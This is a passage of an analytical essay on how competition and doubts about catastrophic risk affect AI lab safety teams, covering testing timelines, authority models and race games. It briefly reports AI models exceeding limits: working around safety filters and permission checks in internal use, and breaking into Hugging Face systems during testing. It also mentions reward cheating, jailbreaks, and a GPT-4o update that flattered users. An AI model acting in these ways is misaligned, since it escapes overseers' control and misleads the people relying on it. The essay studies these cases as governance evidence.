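# How competitive pressure and skepticism about catastrophic risk affect the influence of safety teams in AI labs

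## Safety teams in AI labs and what it means for them to have influence

AI labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Their safety teams are staff whose main job is to find, measure or reduce harm from the lab's own models. Some of that harm is ordinary, such as a chatbot helping a fraudster write better emails. Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm at the other extreme, on the scale of mass death, lasting loss of human control over AI, or human extinction.

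People, including some inside the labs, disagree about how much safety teams shape what a lab does. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that researchers and other staff feared executives would choose profit over safety, and that several thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. In response, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases, and an Anthropic spokesperson said the company might hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests.

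The staff were making two complaints that are easy to confuse. One was about what a lab gives up by being careful, and the other was about whether its leaders think there is much to be careful about. Judging either complaint requires knowing what safety teams do and what it would mean for them to have influence.

### Four kinds of safety work

Alignment researchers try to make a model do what its developers intend and to notice when it doesn't. Labs train models partly by reward, and a model can learn to earn the reward by cheating. According to *How we measure alignment* (2026), OpenAI checks its models with fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which testers try hard to provoke bad behavior.

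Testers measure what a model can do before outsiders can use it. A lab's safety framework is a published policy that states which dangers the lab tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Many of the rules are thresholds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one threshold for a model that could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, and a higher one for a model that could replace the scarce experts needed to make a new weapon.

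Dealing with misuse is a separate job, and much of the work starts after a model is released to the public. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) described platform safety teams that write the usage rules, monitor how people use the models, act against abusers and share what they learn with teams working earlier in development.

Ethics or "responsible AI" staff work on issues such as fairness, toxic output and explainability, usually with the teams that build products. For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 of these staff in 2023. The interviewees worked at eight enterprise and social media companies, so their accounts apply to AI labs mostly by analogy.

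One person may do two of these jobs, and labs divide the work differently. The distinction still matters because the four kinds of work need different things and happen at different times.

### One model, from training to release

Anthropic's Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, is a convenient example. Its development began with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from an enormous body of data. Safety staff can affect what goes into the data and argue about whether to start the run at all. Anyone who thinks the lab should not build the model has to win that argument at this stage, before the lab has spent the money.

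In post-training, the next stage, developers turn the raw predictor into an assistant, in large part through reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). Alignment researchers have their best chance to influence the model at this stage, since they can fix a reward that encourages cheating while the model is still learning from it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) gives a reason to check earlier, which is that risks now emerge earlier, during development. A safety team that has a say only at release can only address those risks late.

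During training, testers work on snapshots, which are saved copies of the model. Anthropic generally tests several, then judges the risk based on the final release candidate and the trend across the earlier snapshots.

Labs usually have their own staff use a model before releasing it to the public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats this internal deployment as a separate stage between research in isolated computing environments and external release, with alignment tests and close monitoring. Monitoring at this stage catches behavior that tests miss. At Anthropic, it found cases, in fewer than one in ten thousand monitored outputs, where the new model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks to finish a user's task.

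The launch decision comes next, and it is seldom a simple yes or no. Anthropic's testers judged that the model might well have crossed the lower weapons threshold but had not crossed the higher one. The company released the same model weights in two forms: Fable 5.1 for everyone, with extra filters on biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos 5.1 for vetted users, with looser filters. OpenAI's tests of its model Astra also affected what the public got without stopping the launch. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published the same month, reports that Astra was the company's first model to reach the level it labels Critical for cybersecurity, and that this required stronger safeguards.

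After launch, misuse teams tighten or loosen filters as they learn what people try to do with the model. When a model is turned into a product, ethics staff typically influence decisions about its features, its default settings and the people it serves badly.

### Influence as a difference made

A safety team has influence to the extent that it affects what the lab trains, releases, delays or changes, compared with what the same lab would do in the same market without the team. Nobody ever observes what the lab would have done without the team, so influence is hard to judge and people rely on things they can count.

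To make a difference, a safety team needs people, computing power, time, access to information, and authority. Computing power matters because testing a large model means running it many thousands of times, on the same scarce chips that the product teams want. A team with less computing power also needs more time. If a full set of tests takes four weeks on 500 chips, a team with 100 chips needs twenty weeks. If the launch is six weeks away, that team will finish 30 percent of the tests, however many people it has.

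Access to information covers training records, internal use, known incidents and the launch plan. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026), from the AI-governance institute GovAI, notes that outside evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces, although the risks also depend on how developers use and govern the models internally. An in-house team that has access only to the model is in much the same position.

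The five do not add up like sums in a bank account. A severe lack of any one can waste the rest.

### Formal and actual authority

A person or team's formal authority consists of the decisions that the written rules assign to them. It can differ from their actual authority, which consists of the decisions they settle in practice. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) presents an economic model of this difference, using "real" to mean actual.

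In the model, a superior has the right to decide, and a subordinate with no formal authority investigates the options and recommends one. Each learns the facts only with some probability. A superior who knows the facts picks the option she prefers. One who does not accepts the subordinate's recommendation, because overruling it blindly could easily turn out worse. If the superior is informed with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*, the subordinate's recommendation determines the decision with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*. With *E* at 0.7 and *e* at 0.9, that is 27 percent.

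Under the 2025 text of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership can approve or reject them. OpenAI stated earlier that year that a board committee can also delay a release over safety concerns. In practice, how often the advisers prevail depends on what they, the leadership and the board committee each know, and on how far their aims agree.

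Aghion and Tirole also show that urgency tends to raise a subordinate's actual authority, since a hurried superior has no time to investigate. But the staff who spoke to Mills do not describe a race between labs as strengthening safety teams, and haste also leaves those teams less time to find anything out. Suppose a rush cuts management's chance of learning the facts, *E*, from 0.7 to 0.2, and the safety team's chance, *e*, from 0.9 to 0.3. The team's advice then settles the matter 24 percent of the time, down from 27, while the chance that neither side knows the facts rises from 3 percent to 56 percent. In Aghion and Tirole's model, nothing happens when neither side knows the facts, because nobody will back an unknown project, but a lab with a launch date can release its AI model anyway.

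A lab's leaders also hear from the product team, and a hurried leader may rubber-stamp that team's proposal instead of the safety team's.

### Where counting goes wrong

Veto counts and headcounts are both misleading measures of a safety team's influence. Suppose a lab makes twenty releases a year and its safety team blocks none of them. Without the team, six would have gone out with a serious flaw, but developers fix five of the six beforehand because they know a review is coming. The team has prevented five flawed releases without using a veto. At another lab, the safety team blocks four releases, but this changes nothing, since the engineers would have held all four back anyway because the software kept crashing.

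A safety team that has never vetoed a product may still have influence, because developers may address harms before the review. Ahlawat and colleagues found that at companies where review had become routine, product teams expected it and so had to think about harms in advance. But a team that everyone ignored would also have no vetoes on record. An applied scientist in the same study, brought in three months before a major launch, recalled being told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think," even though the company had well-defined review procedures. To tell the two situations apart, researchers need to look at what developers changed before the review, and preferably also at similar products that were never reviewed.

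Headcount fails as a measure of influence in a different way, because even a large team may test a model that changes before release. If 150 testers receive a snapshot eight weeks before launch, and further training then makes the model much better at breaking into computers, their findings may accurately describe a model that no customer will use. Ten people with two weeks to test the final version could well matter more. Early testing can still be useful. For some of its biological tests, Anthropic deliberately used an earlier snapshot that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests, because refusals would have hidden what the model could do, and it judged that snapshot representative. The value of early testing depends on whether later training changes what was tested and, if it does, whether the team can test again.

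An unused veto is harder to interpret. It may be working as a threat, it may never have been needed, or everyone may know that its holder would not dare use it. A threat can work even when it is unlikely to be carried out. If a blocked launch would cost $400 million and developers put the chance of a block at 5 percent, they can justify spending up to $20 million to make sure the launch passes, but if they put the chance at zero, the threat gives them no reason to spend anything.

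Anthropic's former pause commitment shows how uncertain such readings are. Until February 2026, the company's safety framework implied that it would stop development and deployment if it could not keep risks acceptable. It then dropped the commitment, arguing that a lone pause would let less careful rivals take the lead. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund write that they had already thought an actual pause unlikely and that an escape clause had made the commitment conditional all along. But they also think the commitment had made releasing a model without adequate protection more damaging to the company's reputation. A rule that a company would probably never apply can therefore still discourage some behavior. It can also have perverse effects. Under the old rule, a model that crossed a threshold could trigger very costly measures or a pause, which, as Anthropic itself argued,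 gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed one. Tying a veto to a test result can thus shift some of the pressure onto the test.

Treating every delay as a safety improvement is a similar mistake. Suppose a team wins ten days, but the repair it wants takes eight weeks, and the lab then releases the same model with the same filters. The team has changed only the release date. The value of a delay depends on how people use it, such as to finish a repair, rerun a test or strengthen a filter. When Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026, the purpose was to let safety and security measures keep up with development, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). But a delay in release does nothing by itself about a model already in use inside the company. As the Anthropic spokesperson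 told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

A safety team can look unnecessary because it does its job well. Ahlawat and colleagues found that even when ethics staff got a product changed, it was hard to work out what harm the change had averted, which made funding hard to keep.

### Two causes that can come apart

Competitive pressure is the loss of customers, investment, staff or technical lead that a lab expects if it moves later than its rivals. Skepticism about catastrophic risk is the view that catastrophic harm from AI is very unlikely, far off, or too speculative to guide today's decisions. Either could weaken a safety team, and a lab can have one without the other. The four labs in the table are invented.

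| | Leaders take catastrophic risk seriously | Leaders are skeptical of catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong competitive pressure** | Alder runs demanding tests, finds the results alarming, and releases anyway because a rival will launch next month. | Birch checks for embarrassing answers and releases as soon as the product works. |
| **Weak competitive pressure** | Cedar holds its model back until the repairs pass a second round of tests. | Dogwood tests slowly and carefully for errors, fraud and privacy leaks, because its customers are hospitals and banks. It does not test for help with weapons or loss of control. |

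People tend to forget Dogwood, where leaders are skeptical about extinction risk but can still be very careful about lawsuits. Its misuse and ethics staff may therefore have considerable influence, while an alignment researcher there would struggle to get a meeting. At Alder, leaders read and believe every finding, but the safety team lacks time and probably also chips, which the product teams need for the launch.

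Alder and Birch can look identical from outside, with the same launch date and the same weak safeguards, but they would respond to different changes. If Alder's main rival dropped out, or if every lab accepted the same delay, Alder could slow down. Birch might slow down too, but it would spend the extra weeks on the product. A frightening and well-documented test result could change minds at Birch or Dogwood, but it would confirm what Alder's leaders already thought.

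Real labs will fall between the cells, and competitive pressure and skepticism can reinforce each other. Leaders who stand to lose a great deal by waiting have a motive to believe the skeptical arguments, so a lab could move from Alder's position to Birch's without learning anything new about the risk.

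## The argument that safety testing slows deployment

Competitive pressure reaches a safety team mainly through the calendar. The testers ask for more weeks, the product staff answer that the weeks cost too much, and somebody has to decide. The product staff's argument goes roughly like this:

1. Testing takes weeks in which the lab could otherwise have released the model.
2. Each of those weeks costs the lab something.
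3. The cost is greater than the harm that the testing prevents.
4. So the lab should cut the testing.

"The testing" in the third premise could mean the whole program or only its last week. Testing usually finds more problems in its early weeks than in its late ones, so a lab might have good reason to drop the tenth week even if it has none to drop the first.

### Whether testing adds weeks

Testers can't begin testing the final version of a model until developers stop changing it. Good tests also take time to develop. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, received its first snapshot of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before Anthropic launched the model in February 2026. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment because it expected the experiments to take a long time to develop. The blogger miclchen used an AI model to help collect this and similar cases from public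 documents, and spot-checked the results, for *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*.

Labs can test a model while they do other launch work, such as setting up the computers that will run it, writing documentation and briefing customers. If that work takes three weeks, a five-week test program delays the launch by only two weeks. Testers can also start on snapshots saved during training, then repeat only the tests that later training might have affected. Automated tests can run overnight.

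Adding testers can also shorten testing. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists nine outside testers for a single developer, most with their own subjects, such as biology, hacking or deception. But outside researchers often share one connection to the model, with a cap on how much they can use it, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Adding testers under the same cap doesn't increase the number of tests they can run, and testers who all use the same method will mostly find the same flaws.

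### What a week of delay costs

When a lab delays a new model, it forgoes income, and if a rival launches in the meantime, some customers may leave for good. The public also has to wait for the model. From the 1970s to the 1990s, critics of the US Food and Drug Administration complained that it was too slow to approve the drugs it did approve (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, 2012). In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted that shifting the company's focus to safety would have drawbacks, but thought they were worth accepting to maintain confidence that US companies were developing AI responsibly (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development*, 2026).

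A flawed release can also delay deployment by weeks. Anthropic released its model Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later the US government restricted it because of a jailbreak (a way around the model's safeguards) that helped with hacking. Users around the world got the model back on July 1, as AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* recounts. We don't know whether another week of testing would have exposed the jailbreak, but if so, it could have prevented an interruption of nearly three weeks.

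Repair time does not always count against testing before launch. If fixing a flaw keeps the model off the market for three weeks, the lab loses those weeks whether testers find the flaw before launch or customers find it afterwards. The difference is the harm the flawed model does while it is in use.

### Whether the cost exceeds the harm

Most releases don't cause disasters, many flaws are small, and a test that finds nothing still costs money. A manager who has seen ten launches go well has some evidence that the next one doesn't need two months of testing.

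The losses from delaying a release are easier to see than the benefits of testing. Carpenter and colleagues describe a similar problem in government agencies that work to deadlines. Everyone can see a missed deadline, and the penalty is certain and quick, whereas the penalty for a poor decision is uncertain, hard to measure and slow to arrive, if it arrives at all. A lab's sales staff can likewise put a figure on a week's delay, but nobody can point to the accident that a test prevented. Even an honest manager will tend to count the losses from delay more fully than the accidents avoided.

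### A worked example

An example with invented numbers helps show how much testing the argument would cut. Suppose a finished model has a serious flaw with probability *q* = 0.3, and releasing it with the flaw would cost *H* = $100 million, including harm to outsiders. One tester finds the flaw at a constant rate, after *m* = 6 weeks on average, so the chance of missing it after *t* weeks is e^(−*t*/6). Each week of delay costs *D*. The lab sets the testing time in advance, tests for the whole period and repairs any flaw it finds.

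The expected total cost is the cost of the delay plus the harm that testing fails to prevent:

*C*(*t*) = *Dt* + *qH* e^(−*t*/*m*)

One more week of testing costs *D* and removes about (*qH*/*m*) e^(−*t*/*m*) of expected harm. At the start that is 30/6, or 5 a week, and it shrinks as testing goes on. The lab should stop when the two are equal, which gives:

*t* = *m* ln(*qH*/(*mD*))

With *D* = 1, the best testing time is 6 × ln 5, or about 9.7 weeks. If *D* rises to 2.5, perhaps because a rival is close behind, the best testing time falls to 6 × ln 2, or about 4.2 weeks.

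| Weeks of testing | Chance of missing the flaw | Expected harm left | Total cost at *D* = 1 | Total cost at *D* = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| 1 | 85% | 25.4 | 26.4 | 27.9 |
| 4.2 | 50% | 14.9 | 19.1 | 25.4 |
| 9.7 | 20% | 6.0 | 15.7 | 30.2 |
| 20 | 4% | 1.1 | 21.1 | 51.1 |

So a lab that faces *D* = 2.5 and tests for ten weeks should cut its testing, since it does no better than a lab that skips tests. A lab in the same market that tests for only one week should test for longer. Dropping the tests entirely makes sense only if a week's delay costs at least *qH*/*m*, which is 5 here. Even then, the lab should keep testing during any weeks that other launch work takes up anyway, because this doesn't delay the launch.

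More testers can shorten the delay without raising the chance of missing the flaw. If four testers work independently for one week, the chance that all of them miss it is (e^(−1/6))^4 = e^(−4/6), or about 51 percent, the same as for one tester working four weeks. At *D* = 2.5, using four testers instead of one saves three weeks of delay, worth 7.5, so the lab should do it if the three extra testers cost less than 7.5 for the week.

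With four testers, the lab should not automatically stop after one week. They find the flaw in 1.5 weeks on average, so *m* = 1.5, and the formula gives a best testing time of 3.1 weeks at *D* = 2.5. Testing for that long lowers the chance of missing the flaw from 50 percent to 12.5 percent. At *D* = 6, the best testing time is zero with one tester and 1.8 weeks with four.

All this assumes that adding testers shortens the work proportionally. If every tester needs a week to build experiments before finding anything, four testers with one week will find nothing. The other inputs are also open to dispute, especially *H*. A leader who set *H* at 15 would get a best testing time of zero even at *D* = 1.

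### Testing times at the labs

In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time it gave to safety tests (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). GPT-4, released in 2023, had undergone six months of testing, while testers of a newer model, o3, had days (The Decoder, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*). The newspaper's sources said that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. A current tester called the change "reckless" (City AM, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*). Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* reports that testers discovered some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities only two months into their work.

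The complaints were also about which models OpenAI tested. OpenAI had promised to test for misuse by training a model further on a subject such as biology, to see how much it could help someone determined to cause harm. The newspaper reported that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. A former technical employee also objected to testing snapshots of a model while developers were still changing it.

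OpenAI answered that the snapshots were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made testing more efficient. It added that no common standard required the extra training. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

Automating the tests answers this objection up to a point. In the worked example, if automation halves the average time to find the flaw, from six weeks to three, the best testing time at *D* = 1 falls from 9.7 weeks to 6.9. At *D* = 2.5 it stays at 4.2 weeks, because each week of testing now finds more and so is worth more. Automated tests would have to find flaws thirty times faster to bring the best testing time at *D* = 1 down to one week. They may well do that for flaws that somebody has already written a test for, but this is much less likely for the kind that took GPT-4's testers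 two months to find.

The contrast between six months and a few days is probably too stark. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to probe GPT-4 about seven months before launch, but it did not say how long any of them had the model. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own, worked on o3 for 15 days by OpenAI's count and three weeks by its own. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that METR still called this a relatively short time and expected that more effort would have drawn better performance out of the model.

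The table gives outside testers' time with some later and earlier models, from the list by miclchen.

| Model | Launch | Outside tester | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
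| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio (biological risks) | 8 days |

The periods in the table don't decline steadily, and many launches are missing because nobody published a figure. But every period is shorter than the 20 business days that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI considers appropriate for most types of serious risk. In the worked example, one tester would have a 49 percent chance of finding the flaw in 20 business days and a 10 percent chance in three.

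By July 2026, some testers were telling Axios that they now had days to test models instead of weeks. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, said the problem arose because labs give access voluntarily, so outside testers have to stay on good terms with them. In September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting the UK institute test it first. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* notes that findings from earlier rounds of testing had led Anthropic to change its defenses, and that a review after launch comes too late for such changes.

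These figures don't cover the labs' own safety teams, who may have a model for months before any outsider sees it, even when outsiders get only three days to test it.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Windows Central reports that OpenAI planned the launch party for GPT-4o, its main model of 2024, before it had the results of the safety tests. Fixing a launch date in advance may cause harm regardless of how long the tests take. The closest measurements of such an effect come from medicine.

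Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees to the FDA and the agency commits to review deadlines. By 2008 it promised a decision on 90 percent of new drugs within ten months. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) compared drugs that the FDA had approved shortly before a deadline with all the others. They counted a drug as having a severe safety problem if its maker later withdrew it or its label received a "black box" warning, the most serious kind. In their original figures, 14 percent of the near-deadline drugs had such a problem, compared with 3 percent of the rest.

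The FDA objected that it could not reproduce the numbers. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five black box warnings, but said the agency's own records had missed many of them. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports his corrected figures for 1993 to 2005. Of 88 drugs approved near a deadline, 15 percent had severe problems, compared with 5 percent of 226 others. The correction lowers the ratio from nearly five to about three. The new ratio is based on only about 13 drugs with severe problems in the first group and 11 in the second, so reclassifying a handful could change it considerably.

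Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reports a different objection from Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director at the FDA, who said the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. But a study put only 28 percent of its drugs in the near-deadline group, so the two sides were evidently counting differently.

The pattern could also arise without deadlines making reviews worse. A drug with doubtful safety data takes longer to review, so it is more likely to be undecided as the deadline nears, and it would have caused more safety problems whenever the FDA approved it. In 2012, Carpenter and colleagues studied the question again using more years of data and statistical matching, which compares drugs that are otherwise similar. They again found that approvals clustered before deadlines and that drugs approved then had more withdrawals, warnings and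 safety alerts. Their data on advisory committees suggested that the problems arise in the last stage of review, when reviewers rush the label and the risk management plan.

In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reanalyzed the 2012 data after correcting what they considered clear errors and adding other variables that might explain the pattern. They found the link neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so both sides of the dispute had a reputation to protect.

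The drug studies therefore give moderate support, at most, to the idea that an approaching deadline makes reviews worse. They do not show that deadlines do more harm than good overall, and Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that the benefits of faster approvals could outweigh the harm. The comparison with AI labs is also imperfect. The FDA reviews other companies' products and can legally refuse them, while a lab reviews its own, so a deadline would probably affect the lab's reviews more.

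### The update that made ChatGPT flatter its users

Bad releases can have causes other than too little time for testing. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of what went wrong.

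The problem came partly from training. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The company believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

Before launch, the results of the automated tests generally looked good, as did those of an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on closely related problems. Some expert testers, who chatted with the model to judge its manner, reported that it felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favorable results and launched the model, a decision it later described as "the wrong call." The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) thought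 the biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and the A/B test over the testers' impressions.

Another month of the same tests would probably have changed nothing, because none of them tested for the flaw. In the worked example's terms, their *m* was close to infinite. The testers' unease was evidence about *q*, the chance that a flaw existed. If it had raised *q* from 0.3 to 0.6, the best testing time at *D* = 2.5 would have risen from 4.2 weeks to 8.3, preferably spent on different tests.

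OpenAI had no rule requiring it to act on such evidence. The tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, while the company used tests for deception and invented facts mainly to track progress. After the episode, it promised to treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence was a tester's judgment and the metrics looked good.

OpenAI's account mentions neither a rival nor a launch deadline, so the case provides little evidence about competitive pressure. It is better evidence about how much authority the testers had. They had access to the model and noticed something wrong with it, but OpenAI overruled them on the basis of a popularity measure.

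### Letting release do the testing

By Sunday, April 27, after a few days of real use, OpenAI's staff could see that the model was misbehaving. They changed its standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

People who defend early release would see this as the process working as intended. Under iterative deployment, a lab releases models in stages, watches how people use them and fixes what goes wrong. OpenAI's *Safety at every step* lists real-world feedback as the last of three steps, after teaching and testing. The best argument for iterative deployment is that a large number of users can reveal rare flaws that testers would probably miss. Suppose a flaw shows up in one conversation in a million. Ten testers who each hold a thousand conversations would together have about a 1 percent chance of seeing it. OpenAI's *Sycophancy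 in GPT‑4o* says ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the rollback. If each held one conversation that week, the flaw would appear about 500 times.

Release also changes *H*, because users expose flaws. For a flaw that the lab can undo, *H* is the harm per week multiplied by the number of weeks until somebody notices. If a flaw does 4 units of harm a week and users expose it in half a week, *H* is 2. In the worked example at *D* = 1, testing justifies a delay only if *H* is above 20, so this lab should launch at once and watch closely. It could reduce the harm further by starting with a small share of users.

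The argument fails when noticing the harm doesn't end it. If a model gives someone the missing step for a biological weapon, *H* is the same whether the lab finds out after an hour or after a year, because restoring the old version does not take the knowledge back. A lab that publishes a model's weights cannot withdraw even the model. Slow harms are also a problem, since a flaw that takes two years to show will have reached everyone by then. Emotional dependence on a chatbot might be one such harm, and users' ratings could hide it, given that the people in the A/B test liked the sycophantic version.

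OpenAI makes much the same distinction. In its account of the GPT-4o update, the company says it relies on real-world use to reveal subtle problems, such as changes of tone, and on extensive testing before launch for the severe risks it already knows about.

Models can also cause harm before a lab has released them and learned from their use. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models for safety, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, wrote in a post quoted by Axios, "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm." Extra weeks of testing may therefore add danger unless the lab can contain the model during the tests. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the Critical level, whether or not the company plans to release it.

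The product staff's argument changes when accidents can happen during development, because preventing them means slowing the training itself. Holding back a finished model, as OpenAI did in September 2026, delays its launch by weeks. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company slowed development that August, after the break-in and early signs that its upcoming model Astra might reach the Critical level for hacking. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company had paused its most advanced training and moved resources to safety. Such a pause can delay every later model as well as the current one, so *D* is probably larger than for a postponed launch. The company later said that the pause had hurt it competitively, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable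 AI* (2026).

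## How competition changes what a lab spends on safety

The testing-time formula took the cost of a week's delay as given, but that cost depends on what other labs do. If every lab tests for ten weeks, none loses its place by testing, but if one stops after two weeks, the others might lose the lead by testing for all ten. A lab that values safety can therefore still cut it because a rival has shortened its testing, or because the lab expects a rival to do so.

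### A game with two labs

In this example, Alder, the invented lab whose leaders believe in the danger and release anyway, has one rival. The two labs race to build the same kind of model, and the winner gets a prize worth 100. Each chooses full or short testing without knowing the other's choice. If they choose the same, each wins with probability 0.5, but a lab that tests less than its rival wins with probability 0.8.

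The winner then releases its model, which causes an accident with probability 0.1 after full testing and 0.2 after short testing. If there is an accident, each lab loses *L*, no matter whose model caused it, and the winner still keeps the prize.

If both labs test fully, Alder's expected payoff is 50 − 0.1*L*. If Alder switches to short testing while its rival still tests fully, its chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 0.8, which adds 30 to that payoff. The chance of an accident rises from 0.1 to 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.18, which subtracts 0.08*L*. Alder gains by switching if 0.08*L* is less than 30, which means *L* is below 375.

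If the rival tests briefly and Alder does the same, Alder expects 50 − 0.2*L*. If Alder tests fully, it wins only one time in five, and the chance of an accident is still 18 percent, because the rival will probably win with a briefly tested model. Alder would give up 30 to lower the chance of an accident from 20 percent to 18, which is worth doing only if 0.02*L* is more than 30, or *L* is above 1,500.

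The table gives Alder's expected payoff at three values of *L*.

| *L* | Both test fully | Alder short, rival full | Alder full, rival short | Both test briefly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 30 | 44 | −16 | 10 |
| 800 | −30 | −64 | −124 | −110 |
| 2,000 | −150 | −280 | −340 | −350 |

Alder does better with short testing at 200 and with full testing at 2,000, whatever its rival does. At 800, Alder does best by copying its rival, so it is stable for both labs to test fully or for both to test briefly, meaning that neither lab gains by changing its choice alone.

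A lab's loss from an accident, *L*, has to be almost four times the prize before full testing becomes stable at all. A company can't lose more money than it has, so an *L* that large probably requires leaders who also count harm to people outside the company, or to themselves.

Part of the reason is that Alder ignores its rival's losses. If it counted both labs' losses from an accident, short testing would stop being worthwhile at 187.5 instead of 375. If it also counted the prize money it takes from its rival, short testing would never be worthwhile. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly separates the risk that a lab imposes on others from the contest for the prize, and adds a third part, how heavily labs discount the future.

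### What the ranges mean for agreements

When *L* is below 375, both labs gain if both test fully. When *L* is 200, for example, each gets 30 instead of 10. But either lab could get 44 by cheating while the other tests fully, so a promise alone is unlikely to hold. This is a prisoner's dilemma. An agreement would need an inspector and a penalty of more than 14 for cheating.

Because labs release models repeatedly, the loss of future cooperation could serve as the penalty for cheating. At *L* = 200, a lab that cheats gains 14 once, then loses 20 in every later round if its rival also stops testing fully. Cheating then leaves a lab worse off if it values each round at more than about 41 percent of the one before. But this threat won't deter labs that expect a single race to settle everything.

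When *L* is between 375 and 1,500, full testing doesn't require the threat of punishment. Each lab wants to test fully as long as the other does, but lacks confidence that the other will. At *L* = 800, Alder should test fully if it thinks its rival is at least 29 percent likely to do so. At *L* = 400, the threshold is 92 percent. Inspectors would help even if they had no power to punish. It would also help if one lab went first, as long as its rival could see the full testing and knew that the lab couldn't go back on it.

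When *L* is above 1,500, both labs would do what an agreement requires even without one. But the labs may have different values of *L*. If the rival's leaders put it at 100, the rival will always test briefly, and Alder will too unless its own *L* is above 1,500. An agreement then has to bind the less worried lab.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, found the same three ranges in a more realistic model. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, while safety research advances at a fixed speed. Once the leading firm's capabilities pass what safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. They race when the risk is low, hold back when it is high, and may do either in the middle range.

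Fudenberg and Koh give a simple test for when two firms do better by both holding back than by both racing, if they start level with each other and with safety research. The yearly risk of disaster from racing has to exceed (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), where *α* − *β* is how fast both firms' profits grow when both race and *g* is the speed of safety research as a share of top speed. If racing raises profits by about 20 percent a year and safety research moves at half of top speed, the threshold is a risk of about 10 percent a year. Even above that threshold, each firm has to expect the other to hold back too. They also found that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until release, since a firm that cheats can build a longer lead before its rival reacts.

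### The race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) presents the best-known model of an AI race, and it predates the actual race. In the model, *n* teams try to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI is safe with probability *s*.

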